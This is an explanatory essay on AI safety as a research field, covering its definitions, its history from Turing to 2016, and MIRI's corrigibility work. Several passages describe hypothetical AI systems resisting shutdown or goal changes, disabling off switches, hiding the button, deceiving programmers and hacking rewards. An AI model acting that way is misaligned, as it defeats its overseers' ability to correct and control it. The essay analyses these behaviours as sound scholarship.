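# AI Safety as a Research Field, and How Academic Computer Science Has Engaged with Existential Risk

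## What is meant by AI safety, existential risk and a research field

AI safety is research that aims to prevent or reduce harm from artificial intelligence. Researchers use the term in two senses. The broad sense covers research on any harm from any AI system, from a program that misreads a blurred medical scan to a chatbot that gives instructions for making a bomb. The narrow sense, also called AI existential safety, covers only research that aims to keep AI from causing an existential catastrophe. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. If machines held all the power and people could never regain it, that would count as such a loss even if everyone survived.

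Whether AI safety is a recognised research field depends on how the term is defined, as does the record of how academic computer scientists have responded to the claim that AI could destroy or disempower humanity. For example, a university department can have a dozen people who study why image software fails and nobody who studies whether AI could cause human extinction.

### Snow, fog and an off switch

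An image classifier is a program that names what is in a photograph. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, measured how badly classifiers trained only on clean pictures do on corrupted ones. They took test pictures from ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, and used algorithms to corrupt them in 15 ways, including snow, frost, fog, motion blur and the grain of low-light photographs, each at five levels of severity. For each type of corruption, they added up a classifier's error rates over the five levels and divided by the same total for AlexNet, an early deep network. The score is given as a percentage, so 100 means the classifier did as badly as AlexNet.

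ResNet-50, a later network, had a better average of 76.7, but it also made fewer mistakes on clean pictures, 23.9 per cent against AlexNet's 43.5. When Hendrycks and Dietterich counted only the extra errors that the damage caused, the improvement almost disappeared, and by that measure the newer networks may even have been slightly worse. They were concerned about classifiers used where mistakes can kill people, not about human extinction.

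*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) discusses a hypothetical machine, starting from Alan Turing's 1951 remark that people might keep thinking machines in their place by turning off the power at strategic moments. A machine with a fixed objective has an incentive to prevent this, even without a survival instinct, because it cannot achieve any objective once it is off. The paper belongs to the study of alignment, which means making an AI system pursue what its designers or users intend.

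Their model is a game between a human and a robot. The robot is considering an action whose value to the human is U. It can act at once and bypass her. It can switch itself off, which is worth 0. Or it can announce the action and wait, and then she either lets it go ahead or presses the switch. The robot's goal is to do what is best for her, but it is unsure of U. Suppose it puts a 60 per cent chance on the action being worth +10 and a 40 per cent chance on −10. Acting at once is then worth 2 on average. Waiting is worth 6, because she will allow the good action and stop the bad one. The robot therefore leaves the switch alone, and its incentive to do so is the difference, 4. For a human who always chooses correctly, the general formula is

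Δ = min{ E[U | U > 0] · Pr(U > 0), E[−U | U < 0] · Pr(U < 0) },

which is above zero whenever the robot gives some weight both to the action being good and to its being bad.

This result depends on the robot's uncertainty. A robot that is sure its action is good gains nothing by asking, and if there is any chance that the human will press the switch by mistake, the robot does better to disable it. The human must also be reasonably competent. With the numbers above, the robot should act without her once she chooses wrongly more than four times in ten. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not give the child an off switch. Other researchers have since reworked the model. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) argues that the 2016 analysis was never fully worked out as formal game theory, and rebuilds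 it as a game in which the human sends the robot messages.

The off-switch paper fits the narrow sense because Hadfield-Menell and colleagues say that its two players could, at the extreme, stand for the human race and the sum of all AI systems.

Do both papers count as AI safety? It depends on who is counting. ETO, the Emerging Technology Observatory at Georgetown University, tracks research trends and had to write its own definition for the purpose: research on making AI systems do their intended job "with minimal adverse side effects when deployed in real-world conditions". Its rules mention noise and corruption in input data by name, so the snow-and-fog paper is in, along with a good deal of work on biased systems. Silva and Oduro (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, a study of 69,290 conference papers, reserve "AI safety" for highly capable systems and for dangers such as misuse, loss of control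 and help with weapons of mass destruction. Robustness goes into a separate class there, so the snow-and-fog paper is out and the off-switch paper is in. Neither definition is a mistake. ETO tells its users to read its figures as estimates, since nobody has an objective definition, and Silva and Oduro describe the definitions as their main design decision. (It is on Silva and Oduro's restrictive definition that safety made up 6.4 per cent of accepted papers in 2025.)

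Research on the safety of current AI systems is hard to separate from research on existential risk. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (Critch and Krueger, 2020) held that the AI systems of 2020 were too limited to threaten humanity, but that a fix for one of their faults might carry over to stronger systems. A fix that worked on weak systems but failed on strong ones would be worse than none, because people would trust it. The paper also argued that fairness and accountability, which many researchers do not count as safety, could become existential issues once AI systems have global influence. It observed that most work relevant to existential safety also bears on some smaller problem, and that researchers tend to explain their work by the smaller problem because it is more concrete. Sorting papers by their stated motive will therefore miss some work relevant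 to existential safety.

### The definition people give and the one they use

The philosophers Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) begin *What Is AI Safety?* with the simplest account, which they call the Safety Conception. On this account, a research project belongs to AI safety if and only if its purpose is to prevent or reduce harm from building and using AI systems. This excludes research on who may legitimately hold power over AI, or on how AI might open up new forms of political representation, because the purpose of that research is not to reduce harm. Harding and Kirk-Giannini expect that many safety researchers would agree with the Safety Conception.

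They argue that the same researchers do not follow the simple account in practice. They borrow a distinction from philosophy between a manifest concept, which people think they are using, and an operative concept, which determines what they actually include. Research on bias, misinformation and breaches of privacy is plainly AI safety under the simple account. In practice it is called AI ethics, it has its own venues and authors, and safety organisations often treat it as marginal.

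Harding and Kirk-Giannini identify two narrower ideas of AI safety. One is that it is about catastrophe. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a private non-profit in Berkeley, California, that helped to found the field, argues for safety research by warning of systems whose incentives conflict catastrophically with what people want. A 2024 paper by David Dalrymple and co-authors, including several prominent AI researchers, describes "The AI Safety Problem" as a threat to humanity's survival or to its control over its own affairs. Wikipedia's entry first defines the field broadly, then adds that it is particularly concerned with existential risk. The two philosophers selected these quotations rather than taking a sample, so the quotations establish that the narrow usage is common among prominent people, but not how common it is among everyone else.

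The other idea is that AI safety is a branch of safety engineering, the older discipline of showing that systems such as aircraft, reactors and software are acceptably safe. On this view, a project belongs to the field if it uses the methods of safety engineering to identify hazards, estimate how likely they are and propose ways to manage them. Neither a philosophical argument about whether intelligent agents tend to seek power nor a scheme for licensing very large models would qualify.

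Harding and Kirk-Giannini also argue that the field should adopt the simple account. When a language model produces hate speech or instructions for making bombs, the cause in both cases is the text it was trained on, and they argue that a definition that separates the two hides this. Tying safety to catastrophe would also exclude much of the technical work that everybody counts as safety research, such as work on robustness, for which they cite the snow-and-fog paper. They add a practical reason, which is that a community that ranks projects only by the harm they would prevent will prevent more harm than one that sets some projects aside in advance. They answer the worry that work on catastrophe would then lose out by saying that it would lose only its automatic priority, and would still rank first if it is the best way to reduce harm.

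The paper's practical argument is weaker than its explanatory one. A community that correctly ranks projects by harm prevented does best by definition, but real funders have no agreed way to compare a measured rate of misdiagnosis with a guessed probability of extinction. Specialising is one way to cope with that, and cancer research is no worse for leaving out heart disease. The descriptive half of the paper still holds whether or not one accepts the advice, and it explains why people who agree on a definition of AI safety can disagree about who is doing it.

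Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025), in *AI Safety for Everyone*, give similar advice based on a review of 383 papers, most of them peer-reviewed. They found mainly work on the concrete faults of existing systems. They warn that equating safety with existential risk may exclude researchers who come to safety from other angles, mislead the public about what the field does, and turn people who doubt the predictions of extinction against safety measures in general. However, their review cannot show which sense of "safety" prevails, because their search was bound to find a broad range of work. They searched for variants of "safe", "robust" and "align", and left out the online forums and most of the preprints (papers made public before or without peer review) in which people worried about extinction do much of their writing.

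### Money, posts and credit

The definition of AI safety matters in practice because, as Harding and Kirk-Giannini point out, a discipline's boundaries affect whom its members read and work with, what standards they hold one another to, and whom governments consult as experts. They recommend that AI companies not keep separate "ethics" and "safety" teams, and that funders of AI safety be open to work that does not present itself as a defence against catastrophe. The definition also affects who gets credit. In their example, two groups run similar experiments on a present-day model, but only one frames its result as a lesson for far more capable systems. Under the catastrophic definition, only that group has done safety research, even though its framing rests on an assumption that the experiment did not test.

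Silva and Oduro describe the same mechanism inside companies. Leading developers publish frameworks listing the capabilities that would oblige them to act, and these converge on weapons, cyber attacks and loss of control. Most have no trigger for racial discrimination, though NVIDIA's and Cohere's cover discriminatory harm. The frameworks determine which tests get built, and the tests affect which research gets funded and published. Silva and Oduro oppose the narrow sense, but any other boundary would have similar effects.

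### Two communities with one name

Safety engineers and people concerned with far more capable AI both say that they work on AI safety. *A tale of two research communities* (2020), a guest post published by the University of York, is a short guide to both groups. Francis Rhys Ward wrote it after working in York's Assuring Autonomy International Programme and shortly before starting a doctorate at Imperial College London, so he knew both communities.

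The safety engineers, in Ward's description, have long worked on real autonomous systems, starting with assistive flight technology. They set safety requirements for a particular system and then gather evidence that it meets them, through testing, formal verification, simulation and expert judgement. One of his examples is hazard analysis for a robot that works alongside people. The other community is newer, and Ward labels it "longtermist", after the view that the long-run future matters enormously in deciding what to do now. It studies AI that could transform society or surpass human intelligence. Its central problem is alignment, and its classic papers use decision theory and game theory. *The Off-Switch Game* would fit in this group. Researchers can't test machines smarter than people the way engineers test a robot, so they have to reason from theory, or study present systems and hope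 the lessons carry over.

Ward places this newer community at the companies DeepMind and OpenAI, research centres in Oxford and Berkeley, and MIRI. He does not mention the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute (GCRI), a small American think tank that studies several threats to civilisation, including AI.

His map is six years old, and its divisions are now less clear. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) drew on more than 100 contributors from 13 countries. Its priorities range from sexual abuse images and chatbots that reinforce users' harmful beliefs to cyber attacks and loss of control. The chapter on building systems is divided into specification, validation and verification, as a safety engineer would divide it. A shared list of priorities does not yet amount to a shared field, since people can sign it without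 reading each other's papers.

### Six markers of a recognised field

Harding and Kirk-Giannini use "field" for any recognisably cohesive community of researchers who inquire into one subject, and they take it as clear that AI safety is one. They allow that some readers will want to see academic departments before they speak of a discipline. Between those two standards there is room for a test with six markers:

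1. A shared problem, which members of the field would describe in much the same way.
2. Accepted methods, so that one member can tell whether another's result is any good.
3. Venues of its own, meaning journals and conferences.
4. Training and posts: courses, doctorates, and jobs that a person can hold for the sake of this subject.
5. Public funding. Private donors can pay for field-building, the deliberate recruiting, training and connecting of researchers, on the strength of their own convictions, while a public agency usually has to satisfy reviewers from outside the circle.
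6. Acceptance by researchers in neighbouring subjects, who cite the work, referee it and hire the people who do it.

Venues, posts and public grants either exist or do not, though their number can vary. For example, according to ETO's undated page, AI safety has no authoritative journal and no single category in the main research repositories. A field can have a shared problem, accepted methods and acceptance by neighbouring fields to varying degrees.

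Methods are one area of disagreement. Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues (2026), in *Studying People to Study AI*, surveyed 93 researchers in AI safety and ethics and interviewed 17. Participants broadly agreed that studies of human subjects produce valuable evidence about harm, but agreed much less about which of those studies produce valid evidence. Technical researchers tended to value such work less than their colleagues did. The team recruited mainly through one conference that aims to bring the different camps together, so the division in the wider field may well be deeper.

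An area of research can also have some of the markers of a field without the others, and the ones it has differ between the two senses of AI safety. Work like the snow-and-fog benchmark can be accepted as ordinary machine learning, so it is respectable and has little need for its own journal. A few rich donors could fund institutes, conferences and salaried staff for existential safety while most computer scientists continued to ignore it.

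Academic recognition does not determine whether a field's claims are true. Parapsychology had a laboratory at Duke University, a journal from 1937 and, from 1969, an affiliation with the American Association for the Advancement of Science, but nobody has demonstrated telepathy. Most geologists wrongly rejected continental drift for half a century. The theorem in *The Off-Switch Game* follows from its assumptions whatever computer scientists think of AI safety, and academic recognition cannot settle whether any future machine will fit those assumptions.

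## How existential risk entered computer science, 1950 to 2016

The idea that thinking machines might take control from people is about as old as the electronic computer. Some famous computer scientists raised it, but hardly anyone in a computer science department did research on it before 2014. The early warnings concerned existential risk, the narrow sense of AI safety. Research on everyday harm from machines developed separately, and a fairly small group brought the two together between 2014 and 2016.

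### Turing, Wiener and Good

Alan Turing, the British mathematician whose work underlies the modern computer, raised the idea in two talks in 1951. *The Off-Switch Game* starts from his remark in one of them about turning off the power. *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?* (Wilks, 2019) quotes the rest of the remark, in which Turing said that the species should feel greatly humbled even so. In the other talk, he said he expected machines to surpass human abilities soon after they began to think, and to take control at some stage. *AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser, 2012) includes that passage in a timeline of early ideas about AI risk. Turing did not discuss what machines in control would do to people.

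Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, a short article in *Science*, Wiener (1960) described an IBM program that learned to play checkers and, after 10 to 20 hours of play, could beat the man who had written it. He concluded from this that people were wrong to think a machine can do only what its makers put into it.

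Wiener worried mostly about speed. A machine may finish its task long before anyone understands how it works, so criticism can come too late to matter. An off switch helps only if people know in time that they should use it. In one of his examples, a bottle factory programmed for maximum output bankrupts its owner with unsaleable bottles before he learns that he should have stopped it six months earlier. In another, a machine decides when to fire the missiles in a nuclear war. It has to learn from war games, because enough real nuclear wars to learn from would probably wipe out humanity. If the scoring rules of the game differ from what the country wants, the machine may win on points while sacrificing national survival. Wiener advised people to be quite sure that the purpose they put into a machine is the one they really desire and "not merely a colorful imitation of it".

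Arthur Samuel, the IBM engineer who had written the checkers program, published a refutation in the same journal four months later. He argued that a machine has no will of its own and produces nothing that people have not put into it. He and Wiener agreed about what the program did but disagreed about whether a result the programmer never foresaw still counts as something the programmer put in. Samuel's point about the will is true of the checkers program, but it does not answer Wiener's example of the bottle factory, which goes wrong without having a will.

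I. J. Good, a British statistician who had worked with Turing as a wartime codebreaker, gave a lecture at an IBM research laboratory in December 1958. In the printed version, Good (1959), in *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata*, predicted an "explosion" once a machine was good enough to design a better machine. It would end either in Utopia or in the extermination of the human race, and he thought that the important thing was to give the machines the aim of serving people. The better-known version of the argument comes from Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. It has five steps:

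1. An ultraintelligent machine is, by definition, one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any human, however clever.
2. Designing machines is one of those activities.
3. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design better machines than people can.
4. There would then be an "intelligence explosion", which would leave human intelligence far behind.
5. So the first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention that people need ever make, provided that it is docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

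The third step follows from the first two. The fourth also assumes that improvement does not get harder too quickly. If each machine designs a successor 10 per cent more capable than itself, then after 50 generations the latest machine is about 117 times as capable as the first. If the gains instead halve each time, from 10 per cent to 5 and then 2.5, capability levels off about 21 per cent above where it started. Both outcomes are consistent with Good's definition. Only the proviso in the last step introduces the danger to humanity, and Good gave no argument there about how likely a docile machine is.

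Good favoured building the machine. He opened his paper by saying that the survival of man depends on doing so early, and most of the paper is a theory of how groups of brain cells store meaning. He also thought, wrongly, that an ultraintelligent machine would probably exist before the end of the twentieth century. Gizmodo noted that discussions of AI rarely leave out his argument about an intelligence explosion. According to James Barrat's book *Our Final Invention* (2013), Good came to suspect late in life that "survival" in his opening sentence should read "extinction".

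Vernor Vinge, a computer scientist and science fiction writer, revived the argument in the 1990s. In *Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) quoted Good in full and predicted change too fast for anyone to control. He thought the physical extinction of the human race was one possible result. The astronomer Martin Rees, who wrote a book on threats to human survival, placed Vinge at or beyond the edge of the visionary fringe.

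### Deleted files and a chess robot

Daniel Weld and Oren Etzioni, computer scientists at the University of Washington, published *The First Law of Robotics (A Call to Arms)* at the main American AI conference in 1994. The title comes from Isaac Asimov's stories, in which a robot may not injure a human being, but the paper is about software. In one example, a user asks a program to bring disk use below 90 per cent, and it does so by deleting files that the user cannot replace.

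Weld and Etzioni's program was a planner, which searches for a sequence of actions that will achieve a goal. They let the user add a condition C that the plan must not disturb, meaning that if C is true at the start, it must still be true after every step. For example, C might be that each file either exists or has a copy on tape, so the planner has to back a file up before deleting it. A weaker condition let the planner violate C along the way as long as it restored C by the end. The method works only for conditions that somebody has written down, so a user who forgets to mention the files could still lose them.

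This was AI safety in the broad sense, with formal definitions and a working algorithm, but it had nothing to do with human extinction. It started from the same problem as Wiener's bottle factory, a goal that leaves out most of what the owner cares about.

Steve Omohundro, an American computer scientist, connected that fault with loss of control. He presented *The Basic AI Drives* in 2008 at the first conference on artificial general intelligence, a small meeting outside the main AI conferences. He argued that a robot whose only goal is to play good chess would be dangerous unless its designers took great care. It would have a reason to prevent people from switching it off, because it could then win no games. It would also have a reason to acquire more computing power and improve its own design, because both would improve its play. And it would have a reason to resist changes to its goal,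 because with a different goal it would play less chess. Nearly any other goal would give the robot the same reasons. Omohundro called them drives, meaning tendencies that will be present unless the designers counteract them. *The Off-Switch Game* later began from the same reasoning and looked for a way to counteract it.

The argument assumes that the system pursues a goal consistently and plans ahead. In *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline*, a history of AI existential safety, Burden, Clarke and Whittlestone (2023) point out that people are generally intelligent but do not behave like that, so general intelligence does not require it. They still think developers will probably build such systems, because a system that pursues goals well is worth more money.

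Burden and colleagues also describe an objection by the researcher Ben Garfinkel, that the goals people choose for AI may not lead to power-seeking even if most possible goals do. Most possible arrangements of an aeroplane's windows leave at least one open in flight, but aeroplanes fly with their windows closed because engineers select for that. Whether AI developers will select against power-seeking depends on whether they see it in weaker systems first. Burden and colleagues think developers may well see it if progress is gradual, unless AI systems suddenly become good at hiding it.

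### The AAAI panel of 2008–09

Eric Horvitz, a Microsoft researcher, was president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the main scientific society for AI, in 2008. He set up a panel on the long-term future of the field and chaired it with Bart Selman of Cornell University. The panel was asked to respond to the fear that people might lose control of intelligent machines, and its terms of reference, still on AAAI's website, mentioned Good's intelligence explosion and Vinge's singularity. The panel had 25 members, including Etzioni, Andrew Ng and Thomas Dietterich. Neither Omohundro nor anyone from MIRI was a member. MIRI, then called the Singularity Institute, had been writing about this danger since 2000.

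The panel's members discussed the subject by email and telephone for several months, and 19 of them met at Asilomar, California, in February 2009. Horvitz and Selman (2009), in *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*, reported that the panel was sceptical overall about an intelligence explosion, a coming singularity and large-scale loss of control. The subgroup on these questions suggested that AI scientists should explain to the public why they were comfortable and how unlikely the radical outcomes were.

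The panel nevertheless saw value in more research on understanding and verifying the behaviour of complex systems, to reduce unexpected outcomes. Some members wanted a better definition of "intelligence explosion" and technical work on how likely one was. The other subgroups dealt with problems that did not depend on an intelligence explosion, including malicious software that learns about its victims, legal liability when an autonomous system makes a serious mistake, and machines that appear to have feelings they do not have.

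Horvitz, Selman and six other members presented the findings at the International Joint Conference on AI (IJCAI) in Pasadena in July 2009, in a session listed as *AAAI Study on Long-Term AI Futures*.

The interim report is good evidence of what leading AI researchers were willing to endorse publicly in 2009, but it gives little reason to share their view, because it contains no vote, no probabilities and no technical argument against an intelligence explosion. It does explain why nobody felt any hurry. The researchers met where biologists had discussed the risks of recombinant DNA in 1975, and Horvitz and Selman contrasted the two meetings. The biologists had urgent new techniques to deal with, while AI scientists openly called their own progress somewhat disappointing.

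In his undated slides *Intelligence Explosion*, Selman recalled that the warnings had come from outside the field and that the panel had found them too alarmist. Five years later, he wrote, a good fraction of AI researchers felt differently, mainly because machines were finally starting to see and hear. He credited this largely to deep learning, the training of large neural networks on large amounts of data. Many researchers had abandoned neural networks, he wrote, and had not predicted this success. Selman was describing an impression and did not say how large a fraction he meant, but his account carries some weight because he had chaired the sceptical panel.

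### *Superintelligence* and its reception

Nick Bostrom, a philosopher who founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford in 2005, published *Superintelligence* in 2014. The book collected arguments from the previous decade, several of them his own. He defined a superintelligence as an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field. His orthogonality thesis held that any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any goal, so people should not expect a machine to be kinder because it is more intelligent. He also developed Omohundro's drives into instrumental convergence, the claim that systems with many different final goals will pursue similar intermediate ones.

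In Bostrom's most famous example, a superintelligence told to make as many paperclips as possible turns the Earth and its inhabitants into a paperclip factory. Asking for exactly one million paperclips does not solve the problem, because the machine can never be completely certain that it has counted correctly. Another count always raises the probability of success slightly, so the machine has a reason to turn the planet into counting equipment. The example depends on a machine that gives no weight to anything except its goal and never treats a job as good enough. Bostrom used it to show how hard it is to state a safe goal, but it is not evidence that engineers would build such a machine.

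Bill Gates and Elon Musk praised the book. Many AI researchers criticised it, and some dismissed it as philosophy. Ben Goertzel (2015), an AI developer who wanted to build general intelligence himself, wrote one of the longer replies. He objected to the suggestion that governments might limit advanced AI to a small set of approved researchers. He also rejected the idea that an intelligent system maximises a reward, which the paperclip example depends on. Ng, who had sat on the AAAI panel, compared worrying about the subject to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun, the best-known researchers in deep learning, all played down the danger at first, though Bengio soon accepted that a few people should probably study it.

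Ng's comparison was an argument about priorities, based on timing. It was fair if superintelligence was centuries away and the research would not take long. It did not rebut Bostrom's reasoning, which includes no prediction of when a superintelligence will arrive.

Stuart Russell, a Berkeley professor and co-author with Peter Norvig of the standard AI textbook, made it harder to dismiss the worry about existential risk as a philosopher's mistake. The textbook's third edition, dated 2010, already listed the end of the human race among the possible results of success in AI. Russell spoke about the danger on a panel at an international AI conference in 2013, before Bostrom's book came out. In April 2014, he and the physicists Stephen Hawking, Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek published an article arguing that the long-term effect of AI depends on whether anyone can control it at all. His standing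 did not persuade some younger researchers, who saw him as a representative of the older, logic-based AI that deep learning was replacing.

### The letter, the grants and an article by two AAAI presidents

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that Tegmark and others had founded in 2014, held a meeting in Puerto Rico in January 2015. The meeting brought AI researchers from universities and companies together with people who worked on existential risk. An open letter released at about the same time called for research to make AI systems "robust and beneficial", and more than 8,000 people eventually signed it. An accompanying paper by Russell, Daniel Dewey and Tegmark set out research priorities, from the effect of AI on jobs to the control of systems much more capable than people. The paper cited the AAAI panel as a forerunner.

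The letter does not mention extinction, so its signatures do not show how many people believed in existential risk. It says that the benefits of AI could be huge and that researchers should work on avoiding the pitfalls. LeCun signed it. An AI researcher could agree with the whole letter and still think that Bostrom was wrong.

Musk promised the institute 10 million dollars, and in July 2015 it awarded about 7 million to 37 projects. Part of the money came from the Open Philanthropy Project, an American funder. About 300 teams had applied. The average grant was roughly 190,000 dollars, which is small for an engineering laboratory but enough to pay a doctoral student for several years. The projects covered both senses of AI safety. Bostrom received money for a centre on AI strategy, while Michael Wellman of the University of Michigan, who had been at Asilomar in 2009, studied the risks that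 AI poses to the financial system. The number of applications is evidence that academics would work on the subject when paid to, but not of what they had believed beforehand.

In October 2015, Dietterich, by then president of AAAI, and Horvitz published *Rise of Concerns about AI* in the magazine of the main professional society for computing. They discussed software bugs, cyber attacks, the difficulty of sharing control between people and machines, and the effect on jobs. They also described what they called the Sorcerer's Apprentice problem, in which a machine does literally what it was told. For example, a self-driving car told to get to the airport as quickly as possible might ignore the speed limit.

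They were still doubtful about the intelligence explosion. They argued that a runaway chain reaction would conflict with what computer scientists know about computational complexity, the study of how much work a problem requires. Some problems become so much harder as they grow that a far better machine can solve only slightly larger versions of them. But they added that systems that redesign themselves might still make significant jumps in ability. Compared with the 2009 report, the article gave a reason for the doubt and conceded a little more. The reason is incomplete, because complexity theory limits how well any machine can solve certain problems but does not place that limit near human ability.

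### Five problems for a cleaning robot

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* came out in June 2016. Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and four co-authors worked at Google, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley, so they were machine-learning researchers writing for other machine-learning researchers. They defined an accident as unintended and harmful behaviour that comes from the poor design of a real AI system, and they explained five kinds of problem with an imaginary cleaning robot:

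1. **Negative side effects.** The robot knocks over a vase because it can clean faster that way.
2. **Reward hacking.** If the robot earns its reward for seeing no mess, it can close its eyes or cover the mess up.
3. **Scalable oversight.** The owner cannot check every action, so the robot has to learn what she wants from a few checks and some rough signals, such as whether the floor looks clean when she comes home.
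4. **Safe exploration.** The robot should try out different ways of mopping, but it should not try putting a wet mop in an electrical socket.
5. **Robustness to distributional shift.** A robot trained in offices may behave dangerously on a factory floor and be quite sure of itself.

Several of these problems were old. The vase example poses the same problem as Weld and Etzioni's deleted file, and reward hacking resembles Bostrom's account of a machine achieving its goals in a way nobody wanted. The experiments proposed for each problem were new. To study oversight, a researcher can train a program to balance a pole on a moving cart, tell it its score in only a random 10 per cent of attempts, and measure whether it learns nearly as fast as a program that always gets its score. Nobody could experiment on a superintelligence, but a doctoral student in 2016 could run this experiment on an ordinary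 computer.

Amodei, Olah and their colleagues wrote that accidents can be discussed productively without extreme scenarios about superintelligent agents, which can make the discussion needlessly speculative. This approach let researchers work on the same problems whether or not they agreed with Bostrom. Others soon built standard tests for such problems. Burden and colleagues describe one, *AI Safety Gridworlds*, as a set of very simple simulated worlds with hazards such as reward hacking and side effects, in which leading algorithms of the day did very badly.

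Four years later, *ARCHES* described a weakness of this approach. A method that stops a robot from breaking vases might fail on a machine that understands the method and can work around it.

In August 2016 Russell founded the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, with about 5.5 million dollars from the Open Philanthropy Project. The center established existential safety research in one of the strongest computer science departments in the world. Selman and Wellman, who had both sat on the AAAI panel, were among the senior researchers who joined him. Russell's group also released *The Off-Switch Game* that year.

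### Were there three eras?

Burden and colleagues divide this history into three eras, over which they say the subject matured "from pure speculation into a rigorous, academic discipline". They describe thought on the subject until about 2000 as extremely speculative. In the 2000s Eliezer Yudkowsky, the founder of MIRI, and Bostrom began a more rigorous period, in which they treated AI systems as rational agents and applied decision theory to them. The third era began shortly after *Superintelligence* and brought money, new institutions and experiments.

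In 2008 the main papers on existential risk were arguments in prose, and by 2016 there were theorems, proposed experiments, a grant programme and a university centre.

The earlier boundary is much less clear. Burden and colleagues omit Wiener, as well as Weld and Etzioni, from their account of the years before 2000, and neither work fits a period of pure speculation. Wiener argued from a program that people could play against, and Weld and Etzioni had definitions and an algorithm. Burden and colleagues also treat Turing's remark that he had no very convincing arguments for his views as a sign of how speculative the early thinking was, but Turing made it in 1950 about whether machines could think, not about danger. The work of the 2000s was less formal than the label suggests. The paperclip factory is a thought experiment, as was much else in Bostrom's early papers. Yudkowsky's main proposal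 from 2004 was that a powerful AI should do what humanity would want if people knew more and thought faster. Burden and colleagues admit that it left many questions open, such as how much people would have to agree.

"Discipline" is also a strong word for the field even in 2023. The same chapter ends by counting only hundreds of people in it, describing many of its fundamental problems as unsolved or poorly understood, and calling for more research. All three authors worked in the field, and the chapter appeared in an introduction to existential risk studies. They therefore knew the ideas in detail, but also had a reason to present the field's history as progress. They omit the AAAI panel, where leading computer scientists had considered the central claim and doubted it. A history that included the panel would look less like steady growth. The formal study of side effects and the philosophy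 of extinction developed in parallel for about twenty years with little contact, then joined quickly once AI systems began to work well.

### Tracing influence through documents

Some lines of influence are secure because later writers named their sources. Vinge quoted Good, and the AAAI panel's terms of reference named both of them. Horvitz (2014), in *One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence*, wrote that the long-running Stanford study of that name had its roots in the panel.

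Resemblance is weaker evidence of influence. Wiener used the tale of the sorcerer's apprentice in 1960, and Dietterich and Horvitz used it in 2015, but the story is well known from Disney's *Fantasia*, so they may not have taken it from him. Wang (2024), in *Contesting AI Safety*, traces the existential-risk view of AI safety back to early cybernetics and quotes Wiener's warning that machines could come to dominate. The two views are certainly alike, but the 2008 terms of reference mention Good, Vinge and Asimov and leave Wiener out, so his article was not an obvious starting point for AI researchers by then. Wang also reads Wiener as saying that capable machines may try to reverse human control. Wiener did compare them to a clever slave who dominates his master, but most of his article is about machines that are too fast and too literal, a danger that doesn't depend on their wanting to rule.

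Muehlhauser's 2012 timeline is also selective. He was running the Singularity Institute when he published it, and he was looking for forerunners. A search through seventy years of writing will find some remarks about dangerous machines, whether or not later researchers ever read them. Such lists seldom include Samuel's refutation of Wiener, though it was as much a part of computer science in 1960 as Wiener's own argument.

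It is also unclear from the papers why opinion moved after 2012. Selman credited machine perception. Burden and colleagues credit both deep learning and *Superintelligence*, without saying which mattered more. The two came within about two years of each other, and most of the people they affected left no record of what changed their minds.

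## The Machine Intelligence Research Institute and academic publication

MIRI has changed course several times since 2000, and unlike most of the AI researchers whose opinions changed after 2012, it wrote down its reasons. It studies existential risk, so its work is AI safety in the narrow sense. It has never been part of a university, but academic computer scientists worked on at least one of the problems it posed.

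### From building the machine to studying it

Eliezer Yudkowsky founded the institute in 2000 with Brian and Sabine Atkins, as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. They wanted to bring about smarter-than-human AI as quickly as possible, and assumed that a more intelligent machine would also be more moral, as MIRI (2024) explained in a strategy update. Yudkowsky then looked into how to make such a machine friendly, decided that the assumption was completely wrong, and turned the institute towards alignment around 2003.

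From about 2006 to 2012, the institute mostly built up communities of people interested in existential risk and in reasoning well. In 2013 it took its present name and began full-time technical research. It published its first research agenda, on what it calls agent foundations, in 2014. A machine that acts in the real world is part of the environment it reasons about, unlike a Go program, which is separate from the board. The machine is also much smaller than its environment and may have to predict its own behaviour. MIRI thought that nobody had a sound theory of how such a machine should reason. According to *MIRI posts its technical research agenda*, an announcement on a discussion forum, the agenda was based on the belief that working on the theory early would make smarter-than-human systems easier to align later.

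### The shutdown problem

*Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) addressed a part of this programme small enough to write down in full. Nate Soares and two of his co-authors worked at MIRI, and the fourth author, Stuart Armstrong, worked at Bostrom's institute in Oxford. The paper appeared at a workshop of the main American AI conference. It defines an AI system as corrigible if the system cooperates when its makers try to correct it or switch it off. Ordinary software cooperates because it has no way to resist, but a system able to plan around its makers would, by Omohundro's reasoning, have a motive to resist.

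Soares and colleagues looked for a utility function, a rule that gives each outcome a number for the agent to maximise, that would meet five requirements:

1. The agent shuts down when the programmers press the button.
2. It does not try to stop them from pressing it.
3. It does not press the button itself or get them to press it.
4. Any program or machine that it builds also obeys the button.
5. Apart from that, it does its normal job.

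Suppose a finished task is worth 10 to the agent and a shutdown is worth s, a number the programmers choose. If s is below 10, the agent does better when nobody presses the shutdown button, so it has a reason to hide the button or deceive the programmers. If s is above 10, it has a reason to get the button pressed. Soares and colleagues point out that an agent unable to reach the button might then do harm on purpose to frighten the programmers into pressing it. The agent has neither motive only if s is exactly 10.

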